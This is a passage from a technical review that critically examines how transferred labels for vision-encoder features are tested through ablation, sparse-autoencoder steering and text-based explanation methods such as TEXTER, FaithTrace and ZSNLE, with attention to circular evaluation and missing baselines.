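Balasubramanian and colleagues found signs of redundancy when they mean-ablated whole layers, starting from the last, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet. In the encoders trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after they removed more than half the layers. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when they removed its last four. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero after they removed the last few layers. Ablating a single layer is therefore more likely to miss something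 in DeiT than in DINOv2. However, these curves measure accuracy on ImageNet classes, not locations, and they do not show how much the heads within a layer overlap.

The curves also leave out indirect effects. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct contributions of CLIP's early attention layers hardly matter, and that removing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three points. Later layers may still rely on an early head's output, so if removing the head's direct contribution has no effect, that is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

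*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a null result of this kind in medical images. One attention head placed 34.6% of its attention on annotations (such as marks added to the picture) in 62% of chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the annotations, the head's attention to the lungs increased by a factor of 1.52, but only in images that had contained annotations. Yet removing the head from a diagnostic classifier changed the classifier's confidence by only 0.0098 on average, with no significant difference between images with and without annotations. A second classifier gave the same result. The paper attributes this to redundancy across heads, but perhaps neither classifier used the annotations for its diagnosis. Painting over the annotations supports the claim that the head responds selectively to them, but does not show that the diagnosis depends on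 them.

To tell these explanations apart, one can remove increasingly large sets of components with the same label. If the effect appears only after several are removed, redundancy probably explains the earlier null results. One can also train a new classifier to predict the background from the remaining components. If it succeeds, those components still contain background information, though the original readout may not use it.

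### Retrieval in the encoder's own space

In a second experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues used CLIP only to choose the components. For a feature p, they selected k components by the same gap in scores and added up their original contributions, without mapping them:

z_p(x) = Σ_{i∈C_k} cᵢ(x)

They then looked for the images whose z_p had the highest cosine similarity to that of a reference picture. For a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other bags made of similar glossy material. For a ball with a spiral pattern, one set of components retrieved spirals and another retrieved objects of the same shape.

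The leopard result is good evidence because CLIP never processed z_p. An error in the mapping could have selected the wrong components, but it could not have made those components group a handbag with leopards. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the components' specialisation comes from the encoders themselves, not from CLIP's alignment.

The evidence consists of example pictures, though, and the team tuned k, the number of components, separately for each reference image. They looked for a value at which the retrieved pictures resembled the reference in some ways but not all, so part of the success comes from choosing k by its results. About three components were enough in most encoders, and about nine in Swin and MaxViT. A stricter test would fix k in advance and use photographs with annotated patterns and materials. It would measure how often the "pattern" components retrieve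 a picture with the same pattern, and compare that rate with the rates for random components and for the "fabric" components.

### Rank correlations with CLIP as the judge

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the scoring function. For each component and each phrase, such as "striped pattern", they measured how similar the component's mapped contribution was to the phrase's text vector in every picture. They correlated these similarities with the ones CLIP's own image vectors gave for the same phrase, then averaged the correlations over the phrases for each feature. They used this average as a stand-in for the component's true importance to that feature.

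They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare this stand-in's rankings with the scoring function's. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The first column below is for rankings of the features within one component, and the second is for rankings of the components for one feature.

| Encoder | Ranking features | Ranking components | Ranking components for "location" |
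|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.531 | 0.684 | 0.818 |
| DINO | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| DINOv2 | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.857 |
| Swin | 0.628 | 0.801 | 0.912 |
| MaxViT | 0.681 | 0.849 | 0.901 |

These correlations are high partly because both rankings use the same maps and the same phrases encoded by CLIP. The scoring function compares each component with the sum of the mapped contributions, and the stand-in compares it with CLIP's image vector, but the maps were fitted to make these two similar. If a map turned a component for sand into one for sea, both rankings would contain the same mistake and still agree. The test therefore shows that the scoring function is a reasonable summary of similarity in CLIP's space, but it doesn't show that the labels are right for the target encoder.

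"Location" was a favourable choice for the ablation because it had the highest or second-highest correlation of the seven features in every encoder. In DINOv2, the correlation was 0.597 for "pattern" and 0.510 for "shape", so ablating components chosen for "shape" might not work as well. To judge the components without CLIP, one could replace its image vectors with annotators' labels and rank the components by how well their unmapped contributions separate pictures with a given attribute from pictures without it.

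## Steering labelled features in a model that cannot answer in words

Removing a feature affects only the pictures in which it was active, so removing a "water" unit changes nothing for a desert photograph on which the unit is inactive. Steering can activate the unit on that photograph and show whether a segmentation head then labels any of it as water. Steering can also reveal the influence of a unit whose removal has no visible effect because other units carry the same information.

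There is little direct evidence for encoders trained without captions. The clearest experiments on DINOv2 are a few demonstrations whose labels didn't come from CLIP. Most of the more systematic measurements are of encoders trained with text.

### The operation

Take the activation vector x of one image patch at some layer. The sparse autoencoder computes an activation fₖ(x) for each unit k and rebuilds the vector as

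x̂ = D f(x) + b

where the column dₖ of D is the unit's decoder direction. The rebuilt vector isn't exact, so there is an error e = x − x̂. To steer unit k, one replaces fₖ(x) with a chosen value v, decodes the result and adds e back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (v − fₖ(x)) dₖ

The remaining layers then run on x′ as usual. Setting v to zero removes the unit's contribution, and raising it above the current value, fₖ(x), amplifies that contribution. In the common kind of autoencoder whose activations can't fall below zero, a negative v is outside the range the unit takes on real pictures. Without the error term, the output would change even at v = fₖ(x), and the autoencoder's inaccuracies would look like an effect of steering.

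Steering changes the model's activations only along the unit's decoder direction, while separate weights in the autoencoder's encoder determine when the unit fires. Suppose a unit fires on both lakes and blue tarpaulins, and its decoder direction makes a segmentation head predict water. The unit would pass a steering test for "water" even though it isn't selective for water. Steering therefore tests the direction's downstream effect, and the images that activate the unit need a separate check.

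Steering one unit also affects others. Encoding x′ again shifts the input of unit j by (v − fₖ(x)) aⱼ·dₖ, where aⱼ is that unit's row of encoder weights. If aⱼ·dₖ = 0.3, raising "water" by 10 raises the input of a "boat" unit by 3, which may be enough to make it fire. Some overlap is unavoidable when a dictionary has thousands of directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

### A readout that did not supply the label

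DINOv2 returns vectors, so a readout has to make the effect of steering visible. The aligner is a tempting choice because it gives an answer in words, but it is circular if it also supplied the label. Suppose the unit belongs to the encoder's final representation. The aligner's score for a phrase with text vector t is t·(Wᵀx + b), with the aligner's own offset b, and steering changes it by

(v − fₖ(x)) t·Wᵀdₖ

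If all text vectors have the same length, the phrase nearest the mapped feature has the largest t·Wᵀdₖ. Turning the feature up must therefore raise the score of its own label more than that of any other candidate, whatever the feature represents. The bird feature that the aligner mislabelled "waterbird" would pass this test. Steering at an earlier layer makes the outcome less certain, but the aligner still confuses the same concepts.

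A classifier or segmentation head trained on people's annotations avoids this circularity because it doesn't use CLIP. It can still learn misleading correlations from its own training pictures. In the earlier example, a snow unit received the label "ski" through a shared dictionary. If the encoder represents snow but not skis, a linear readout fitted by regression to that example's 10,000 photographs would have to predict skis from snow, with a slope of 0.89. Turning the snow unit up would raise the ski score by 89% as much as the snow score, and someone who recorded only the ski score would think the label was right. The readout needs training pictures that show snow and skis separately, and the experimenter needs to compare both scores.

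### Stevens and colleagues: birds, sand and cars

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP and DINOv2 using a sparse autoencoder for each encoder. Each autoencoder had 24,576 units and was trained on patch vectors from layer 11 of 12. They named units by looking at the images that activated them most, then suppressed a unit and compared the readout's answers before and after.

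For CLIP, the readout was a linear classifier trained on 200 bird species, with 79.9% accuracy. For DINOv2, it was a linear head that assigns each patch one of 151 classes from ADE20K, with a mean intersection over union of 35.1%. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that this is well short of the state of the art but consider it sufficient for studying the features.

| Encoder | Suppressed unit | Answer before | Answer after |
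|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| CLIP | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| CLIP | Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| CLIP | Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| DINOv2 | Sand | Sand | "Earth, ground" and "water" |
| DINOv2 | Painting | Painting | Painting gone |
| DINOv2 | Toilet | Toilet | Toilet gone |
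| DINOv2 | Bed | Bed | "Pillow" for the pillows, "table" for the bedspread |
| DINOv2 | Car | Cars | Cars gone, and a van too |

The bird examples are quite persuasive. In each one, the species the classifier chooses after the marking is suppressed resembles its original choice but lacks that marking, which is the mistake one would expect from the label. But only the segmentation examples use an encoder trained without captions.

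In the segmentation examples, Stevens and colleagues suppressed the unit in every patch, ran DINOv2's last layer and then applied the head. The rest of the scene kept its classes, with exceptions such as the van. They conclude that the units are functionally independent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because setting v = 0 doesn't alter patches where the unit was already zero. Those patches can change only through attention to other patches in the last layer. Raising the "sand" unit on patches of sky and wall would be a harder test of independence.

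The head must also give every patch some class. If it relied on a direction for pale, fine-grained surfaces to recognise sand, suppressing that direction would also produce "earth" or "water". The van suggests that "car" is too narrow a name for a unit that may cover motor vehicles in general.

All of this evidence is qualitative. Stevens and colleagues chose the units by hand through an interactive interface, and they report no success rate over many units and no comparison with random units. The examples show that a single DINOv2 unit can control a readout's output about an object, but they don't test borrowed labels.

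Stevens and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 shows how a label borrowed from another model can be wrong. One CLIP unit responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. They searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a unit that fires on the same pictures, but the ImageNet images that activate it most show lamps. If they had matched units on the Brazilian pictures alone, they would have labelled a lamp unit "Brazil". Steering that unit and passing the result to a segmentation head with a class for lamps might have exposed the error.

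### Joseph and colleagues: how many CLIP units can be steered

CLIP's own text encoder can serve as the readout for its image encoder. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used it to measure steering over thousands of units. They encoded a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and for each picture converted the similarities to all the words into probabilities. Then they set a unit to the same value in all patches and computed the probabilities again. If P(c) and P̃(c) are the probabilities of word c before and after steering, the unit's steerability is

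S = average over images of Σ_c [P̃(c) − P(c)]²

If the probability starts out spread thinly over the vocabulary and steering divides it equally among n words, S is about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues called a unit steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than about ten words. In a sample of 12,000 units from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. Steering about 100 of these moved all the probability to one word. Across CLIP's deeper layers, 10% to 15% of units were steerable. Single neurons were steerable about as often, but there are far fewer of them. Steering a quarter of the layer's SAE units could reach about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of its neurons.

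These percentages reflect how strongly units concentrate their effect on a few words, not how many labels are correct. Joseph and colleagues point out that those words may be unrelated. A unit that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5, while one that spread its effect evenly over twelve words for water ("lake", "river", "sea" and so on) would score 0.08 and count as not steerable. The score also depends on which words are in the vocabulary. One unit promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without concentrating on any one of them, and the researchers suspect that the right word was missing from the list.

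The list of promoted words is more useful for checking a label than the score is. A unit that promotes "apache" might represent the people or the helicopter, but this one also promoted "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", so it represents the helicopter.

Joseph and colleagues measured steerability at v = 150, because higher values had no further effect. Normalisation probably explains the plateau. When v is very large, (v − fₖ(x)) dₖ dominates the vector, and rescaling to a standard length removes almost everything that came from the picture. The comparison with text embeddings then depends almost entirely on dₖ. For a unit near the end of the network, this is almost the same as looking up the nearest phrase to its direction, so it can't independently check a label found that way. Joseph and colleagues also mention one possible reason why many units had diffuse effects, which is that such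 strong steering may push activations too far from their normal range.

### Ferrando and colleagues: asking a language model what it sees

A vision-language model can describe the result of steering in words. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave such models a plain white image, added one unit's decoder direction at every position in the vision encoder, and asked the models to describe the highlighted element.

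Both of their encoders were trained with captions. Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, which was trained on paired images and texts, and keeps it frozen while the language model learns to use its output. InternVL3 trains its encoder, InternViT, jointly with the language model, so the encoder also adapts to producing text. In both cases, the language model can describe a steered vector because it was trained to interpret vectors from that encoder.

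Ferrando and colleagues scored a unit's description by generating images from it and using AUROC to measure how well the unit's activation separated those images from random ImageNet photographs. They tested 1,000 SigLIP units, with random directions of the same length and directions taken from other units as controls.

| Basis of the description | AUROC | Mean activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
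| Steering on a white image | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| Top-activating images | 0.740 | 0.365 |
| Steering on top-activating images | 0.806 | 0.518 |
| Random direction | 0.439 | 0.008 |
| Another unit's direction | 0.448 | 0.008 |

The controls are the strongest part of this evidence. The language model produces a fluent sentence for any direction, but only the correct direction produces a sentence that predicts the unit's activations. Steering alone did worse than looking at the top-activating images, and combining the two worked best.

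Steering does help with concepts that occur together. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 units for which descriptions from steering and from top-activating images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For many of these, steering correctly produced a description of the background, while the top-activating images led to a description of an animal. This happened for 125 units in Gemma 3 when heatmaps marked the active regions. For one unit, the description from the top images was a bird on a flowering branch, while the one from steering was a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Steering avoids this mistake because it uses a white image, which contains no animal to describe. But the 300 units were selected as extreme cases, so the mistake is presumably rarer among the others.

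The language model can also invent a concept. When Ferrando and colleagues showed three sizes of Gemma 3 the white image without steering, the two smaller models described a blank space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake "bird" for the meaning of a unit that had no effect.

They also found SigLIP units for depth and for converging perspective lines, although Thasarathan and colleagues had reported such units only in DINOv2. They call their own finding anecdotal, but it suggests that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the encoder.

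### Attaching a language model to DINOv2

One could connect a language model to DINOv2 and ask the same question. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used captioned images and visual question-answering data to train a linear map from a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen language model. This map is another aligner, and it can learn the same kinds of false association from its training captions.

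Kravets and colleagues steered inside the language model, where they changed the image patches' vectors along directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on text. They didn't intervene on DINOv2, so their results don't test the labels of its units.

A language model used to describe the effects of steering can add details of its own. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove one object from the model's description of each of 100 photographs. The object disappeared from 96 of the descriptions, but 49 of these contained new details that were not in the picture. After they removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person in a white shirt with a red scarf. They explain that subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible. In a steering experiment on DINOv2, such invented details could be mistaken for side effects of the steered unit.

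### Turning steered vectors back into pictures

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) steered units in DINOv3, which learned without captions, and in SigLIP 2. They used an image decoder to turn the steered patch vectors back into a picture, so the readout needed no words. For one unit, the top-activating images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the common factor could also have been pose or flight. When they turned the unit up, the tail became whiter, which supports a label about colour.

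Steered reconstructions gave a modest amount of extra information. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra to predict which of two photographs activates a unit more. With DINOv3 and bird photographs, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8% when they added the reconstructions to examples of high and low activation. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%.

Steering did not always change the steered unit's own response as intended. For units in patch vectors, the response moved in the right direction in only 64.4% of cases and changed steadily with steering strength in 63.1%. This seriously limits any test of labels. If turning up "water" doesn't reliably increase the unit's own response, a missing effect on the readout is only weak evidence that the label is wrong.

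Steering worked better for units in the summary vector of the whole image, where the change was in the right direction in 87.0% of cases. The image decoder can't use that vector, so Gu and colleagues found the patch units that most influenced each summary unit and steered along a weighted combination of their directions. As a baseline, they moved the patch vectors along the gradient, the direction that raises the summary unit fastest for a small step. When the steering strength exceeded about 1% of the combined size of the patch vectors, the reconstructed picture collapsed and the target's response fell.

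### A test for the "water" unit

None of these experiments steers a unit with a transferred label in a caption-free encoder and then checks the effect with a readout that was not used to assign the label. Such a test could mostly use existing methods. For the "water" unit in DINOv2, one could train a linear segmentation head on human annotations, with separate outputs for water, boats, sky, sand and other likely alternatives. The training images should include some of water without boats and some of boats without water.

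The range of v should come from ordinary photographs. If 99% of the unit's non-zero activations are below 8, one would steer to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and not count an effect that appears only at 40. Even 8 may be abnormal on a patch of dog fur, so it helps to include scenes that could plausibly contain water, such as a dry ditch or an empty bath. One can also measure the distance from each steered vector to its nearest neighbour among natural vectors, and discard cases where that distance is much larger than it is for vectors from new photographs. The autoencoder's accuracy on the test photographs also needs checking, because *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering CLIP can harm performance when the autoencoder reconstructs the data poorly.

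Plotting the water score against v gives a dose-response curve, which should rise steadily over the normal range. Steering should happen at least one layer before the end, because if a linear head with weight vector r is applied directly to the steered vector, its score changes by (v − fₖ(x)) r·dₖ, and the curve is a straight line by construction.

The average curve can hide large differences between pictures. An average rise of 2 in the water score could mean that the score rose by 4 in half the photographs and did not change in the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats this consistency across contexts as a separate question. Here, one could simply report the share of photographs in which the water score rises.

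A wrong-label control could take 20 units with different labels, change each vector by the same distance, and record the change in all 20 class scores, divided by each class's usual variation. A label is a hit if its class score rises more than the other 19. Randomly assigned labels would give one hit on average, and five or more in fewer than one trial in 200. The set should include concepts that often occur together, since telling water from boats is much harder than telling water from bicycles.

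Random units are a better control for steering than for removal, because steering can change an inactive unit as much as an active one. When Joseph and colleagues removed random SAE units from CLIP on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy hardly moved from 22.4%. But only a small share of the units is active on any patch, so removing random ones often changes nothing, whether or not the labels of the deliberately chosen units are accurate.

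To measure side effects, one would record how much each unrelated score changes and how many patches with other annotations change class. The scores should be raw, because if they are converted to probabilities that add up to one, a rise for water forces the others down. One could also steer only the left half of the picture. If the label is right, water should appear mainly there, although attention may carry some of the effect to the right half. Setting a threshold in advance, such as requiring the water score to change at least five times as much as the average unrelated score, would prevent a generous reading of the results afterwards.

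As with removal, a flat curve would not show that the label is wrong. *Beyond Interpretability* points out that the features that matter for reconstructing an encoder's vectors need not be the ones that help with prediction. Repeating the test with image retrieval, or with a second head trained on different photographs, would help to distinguish a wrong label from a feature that the readout does not use.

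## TEXTER: labels for what drives a prediction, not for the whole image

Ablation and steering test what a feature does across many images, but researchers also use transferred labels to explain a single prediction, such as why a classifier called one photograph a cat. The obvious method is to map the photograph's vector into CLIP's space with the aligner and take the nearest phrases. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* that these phrases describe what is visible, not what the classifier used. In their example, the classifier predicts "cat" and the nearest phrase is "cushions", while their method, TEXTER, returns "whisker spots".

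The feature with the largest activation can contribute little to the prediction. Suppose a cushion unit has an activation of 5 and adds 0.1 to the cat score for each unit of activation, while a whisker unit has an activation of 2 and adds 1.5 per unit. The vector points mostly towards cushions, but whiskers contribute 3 of the 3.5 points in the score.

"Whisker spots" could still be the wrong answer for the real photograph, because many cats lie on sofas and a classifier could well have learned to use cushions as a cue. A person would give "whisker spots" as the reason, but that isn't evidence about the classifier.

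### From a photograph to a phrase

TEXTER first measures how much each unit contributes to the score F_c of the predicted class c. It uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the score along a straight path from a baseline z′ to the actual activations z:

sⱼ = (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · (1/M) Σₘ ∂F_c(z′ + (m/M)(z − z′)) / ∂zⱼ

The baseline is zero and M is 100. If the classifier head is linear, the gradient is the same at every step, so the score is activation times weight, as in the cat example. The units can be the coordinates of the encoder's vector or the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on it. TEXTER keeps the six units with the highest scores.

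It then searches for an image that maximises the sum of the six activations. Over 512 steps, the optimiser changes the phases of the image's frequency components but leaves their magnitudes fixed, which keeps the result closer to a natural picture. Yamauchi and colleagues call the resulting image the concept image. The original photograph affects it only through the choice of the six units, so two cat photographs with the same top six should get nearly the same concept image.

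Finally, the aligner maps the vectors for six crops of the concept image into CLIP's space. TEXTER then ranks 130 short descriptions by their average similarity to the crops. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 of the descriptions from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, wrote the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. The aligner learned from ordinary photographs, so it may be less accurate on synthetic concept images.

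### Do the concept images keep the class?

Yamauchi and colleagues gave the concept images back to the classifier and counted how often it predicted the same class as it had for the original photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes. The last column compares the classifier's confidence in that class for the concept image and for the photograph.

| Encoder | Top-1 accuracy without SAE | Top-1 accuracy with SAE | Confidence ratio with SAE |
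|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

For the two transformers, the classifier recognises the concept images only with the sparse autoencoder. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing many concepts in each coordinate. For DINO ResNet-50, the autoencoder makes the concept images worse, and more than half of them lose the original class.

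A low score is good evidence against a concept image, and the team treats it as a warning sign, but a high score is weaker evidence for it. TEXTER chose the six units because they raise the score for "cat", then built an image to activate them. If the optimisation succeeds, the model should nearly always predict "cat", even if the image looks like nothing in the photograph. The check also happens before TEXTER assigns any words, so it can't detect a wrong phrase.

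### Reading the CLIP-Scores

Yamauchi and colleagues tested the phrases on the PASCAL VOC dataset, whose photographs often contain several labelled objects. They retrained only the classifier heads and explained the top-scoring class in each of 100 test photographs with three descriptions. They scored the descriptions with CLIP-Score, which here measures the similarity between the text and the concept image in CLIP's space. With DINO ViT-S/8, random descriptions from the bank scored 0.2182, Text-to-Concept 0.2224 and TEXTER 0.2334.

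TEXTER scores 0.0152 above the random descriptions and Text-to-Concept scores 0.0042 above them, so TEXTER's gain is more than three times as large. Its lead over Text-to-Concept is only 5% of the score, but the scores span a narrow range. The random descriptions reach 93% of TEXTER's score without using the concept image, partly because every scored text begins with "a photo of" and the class name, and partly because the language models wrote every description to fit a predicted class.

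The highest possible score is unknown. Scoring the three descriptions in each bank that CLIP rates highest would give that maximum and show whether 0.0152 is most of the possible gain or a tenth of it. The paper also reports no error bars. If the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.03 across photographs, the standard error over 100 photographs would be 0.003. TEXTER's lead would then be clear, but Text-to-Concept's lead over random descriptions could be chance. TEXTER also came first with all five encoders.

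Text-to-Concept is also at a disadvantage in this test because it maps the whole photograph, whichever class is being explained, and the bank combines the descriptions for every class the classifier detected. For the prediction "person" in one photograph, it returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". Restricting Text-to-Concept to the descriptions written for "person" would remove some of these errors without using a concept image.

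### The judge and the method share a ruler

CLIP-Score favours TEXTER by construction. TEXTER picks the descriptions closest to the concept image in CLIP's space, as estimated by the aligner. CLIP-Score then measures how close those descriptions are to the same concept image in the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16. If the aligner were perfect, TEXTER would choose descriptions by almost exactly the score used to evaluate it.

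The score tests whether the aligner places the concept image in roughly the right position, but not whether that image represents what the classifier used. If a bug replaced every concept image with a photograph of a bicycle, TEXTER would choose the descriptions closest to a bicycle, the judge would compare them with the bicycle, and TEXTER would still win.

The team also had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a picture from each set of descriptions. They then encoded the picture and the concept image with the classifier's own encoder and compared the two vectors. For DINO ViT-S/8, the cosine similarities were 0.369 for random descriptions, 0.393 for Text-to-Concept and 0.408 for TEXTER. This test doesn't use CLIP to score the descriptions, but the scores still depend on similarity to the concept image.

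Yamauchi and colleagues made that choice because comparing a text with the original photograph rewards it for describing the photograph, and "cushions" might do that well whether or not cushions drove the prediction. They also ran this comparison on ImageNet, where Text-to-Concept did best on every measure with every encoder. The table shows the results for DINO ViT-S/8, along with a test that covers up parts of the photograph.

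| Test | Random | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score with concept images, PASCAL VOC | 0.2182 | 0.2224 | 0.2334 |
| CLIP-Score with concept images, ImageNet | 0.2260 | 0.2243 | 0.2337 |
| CLIP-Score with original photographs, ImageNet | 0.3081 | 0.3184 | 0.3098 |
| Insertion, PASCAL VOC (higher is better) | 0.4319 | 0.4465 | 0.4698 |
| Deletion, PASCAL VOC (lower is better) | 0.3194 | 0.3276 | 0.2925 |

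Each method scores higher than the other on the image it used to select its texts, which would be expected even if neither method had any connection to the classifier's decision. The ImageNet rows also show why the random baseline matters. When compared with concept images, Text-to-Concept's texts score below random descriptions, which a comparison with TEXTER alone would not show.

### Covering the region a phrase names

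The insertion and deletion test measures the classifier's response instead of similarity. For each phrase, CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes text as input, scores how well each part of the photograph matches the phrase. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the best-matching parts first. The deletion test starts from the photograph and removes those same parts first. Each test's result is the area under the class score curve, so a good phrase should give a high value for insertion and a low one for deletion.

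TEXTER had the best value in both the insertion and deletion tests with all five encoders. With DINO ViT-S/8, it improved on random descriptions by 0.038 for insertion and 0.027 for deletion. With ResNet-50, the insertion gain was only 0.008. These tests are better evidence than the CLIP-Scores because the concept image plays no part in the scoring, and a phrase that points to the wrong object should score badly.

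The test can't distinguish two properties of the same object. "Whisker spots" and "pointed ears" may produce somewhat different masks, but "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels, as Yamauchi and colleagues point out. Giving CLIPSeg the class name would be a useful control. "Cat" would probably do very well in both tests, although it explains nothing about the prediction. If TEXTER's phrases did no better than the class name, the test would show only that they refer to the right object.

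### A retest in the classifier's own space

The same team has since published a less favourable assessment of TEXTER. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) introduce FaithTrace, which asks how the class score changes when the encoder's vector moves slightly towards a phrase. They find the direction v that raises the mapped vector's similarity to the phrase fastest, scale it to length 1, and compute

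∇F_c(z) · v

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score for the predicted class. FaithTrace chooses the descriptions with the highest values. The team also moved the vector by 1% to 32% of its length, towards the phrase (insertion) and away from it (deletion), and added up the changes in confidence. For both, a higher value is meant to be better. These are the results for DINO ViT-S/8, with the first two columns for the single best description and the last two for the best three:

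| Descriptions chosen by | Mean change in class score | Share that lower the score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.027 | 78.7% | −0.073 | 0.132 |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.003 | 48.7% | −0.083 | 0.129 |
| TEXTER | −0.008 | 62.5% | −0.074 | 0.130 |
| FaithTrace | 0.047 | 4.2% | 0.110 | 0.397 |

By this measure, TEXTER's first choice counts against the predicted class in nearly two thirds of cases, and its larger moves are no better than those of random descriptions. DINO ViT-S/8 is the only one of the five encoders with which TEXTER did not beat Text-to-Concept on the first measure. But it is also the case closest to DINOv2, because it is the transformer trained without captions or class labels, to which the team added a classifier.

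The deletion column again shows why a random baseline is needed. Moving either towards or away from a random description lowers the classifier's confidence. Large steps in almost any direction apparently do some damage, so a positive deletion value means little unless it is well above the random baseline of 0.132.

FaithTrace's row is circular, because the method selects descriptions by the first measure and the other measures follow the same direction. All the directions also come from the aligner, so a phrase that the aligner confuses with the right one, such as "waterbird" for "bird", can still get a high value. Oddly, 78.7% of random descriptions count against the class that language models wrote them to fit. This may be because CLIP's text vectors lie in a different region from its image vectors, so a move towards any phrase has a large component unrelated to the phrase's meaning.

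This measure shows whether more of a concept would raise the score, not whether the concept contributed to the score in a given photograph. For a linear head, the value depends mostly on the class and the phrase, so "blue plumage" could get a high value for a photograph of a grey bird. In one example, the classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron show wetlands, so the background is a plausible cause of the mistake. Pasting the same jay onto a dry background would test this.

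### ZSNLE: mapping text into the classifier's weight space

*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) connects words to a classifier without CLIP. The method, ZSNLE, starts from the named class vectors in an ImageNet classifier's head. It encodes a phrase such as "an image of a tench" with MPNet, a text encoder trained without images, and trains a small network to map the result to the class vector for tench. Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then map any phrase to a vector in the same space as the class vectors.

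To test the map, they trained it on 900 classes and used it to supply vectors for the other 100. Choosing among all 1,000 classes, the classifier correctly identified 33.3% of photographs from the new classes with ResNet-50 and 21.5% with DINOv2. These results are respectable for so little training data. But a new class name resembles the training names much more than "whisker spots" does, so the map is presumably less reliable for parts and colours.

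A language model, GPT-2, then writes the explanation. At each step, ZSNLE steers it towards words whose mapped vectors resemble the photograph's vector. This again compares the text with the whole image, and Sammani and Deligiannis report that background objects can dominate the explanation. In one example, jars behind a pill bottle led to a sentence about caffeine and garlic powder.

ZSNLE writes 20 sentences for each photograph and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score. Sammani and Deligiannis wanted a selection rule independent of the similarity that had guided the writing, but they also used CLIP-Score to evaluate the result. On ImageNet-X, a dataset of written explanations for ImageNet photographs, ZSNLE scored 30.15 with DINOv2, compared with 28.38 to 28.53 for four models trained on such explanations. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations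 above the mean. If ZSNLE's typical sentence were no better than those of the trained models, a standard deviation of 0.9 points among the 20 could produce the whole lead. Reporting the score of a randomly chosen sentence would show whether the lead comes from selection.

The supervised models' CLIP-Scores are also identical for every encoder, from ResNet-50 to DINOv2. Their sentences apparently stay the same when the classifier under study changes, yet they score only 1.6 points less than ZSNLE. A sentence can get a high CLIP-Score by describing the photograph well, regardless of which model made the prediction.

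With DINOv2, ZSNLE did worse than the supervised models on the measure that uses the classifier's own features. Sammani and Deligiannis generated a picture from each explanation and measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the photograph's. The similarity was 0.314 for ZSNLE and 0.354 to 0.362 for the supervised models. Sammani and Deligiannis consider cosine similarity a poor measure of meaning because it ignores vector length, though ZSNLE uses it to choose words.

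They also tested short concepts by adding the 15 best-matching ones to each class name before computing the class vector. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.0%. But the method chose those concepts because they were similar to the encoder's vectors, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the words are right. With another encoder, BEiT-L, the top concept for a tench was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the encoder's division of the picture into patches makes the fins look like legs, but an error in the map would explain the label just as well.

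### Predictions with a known reason

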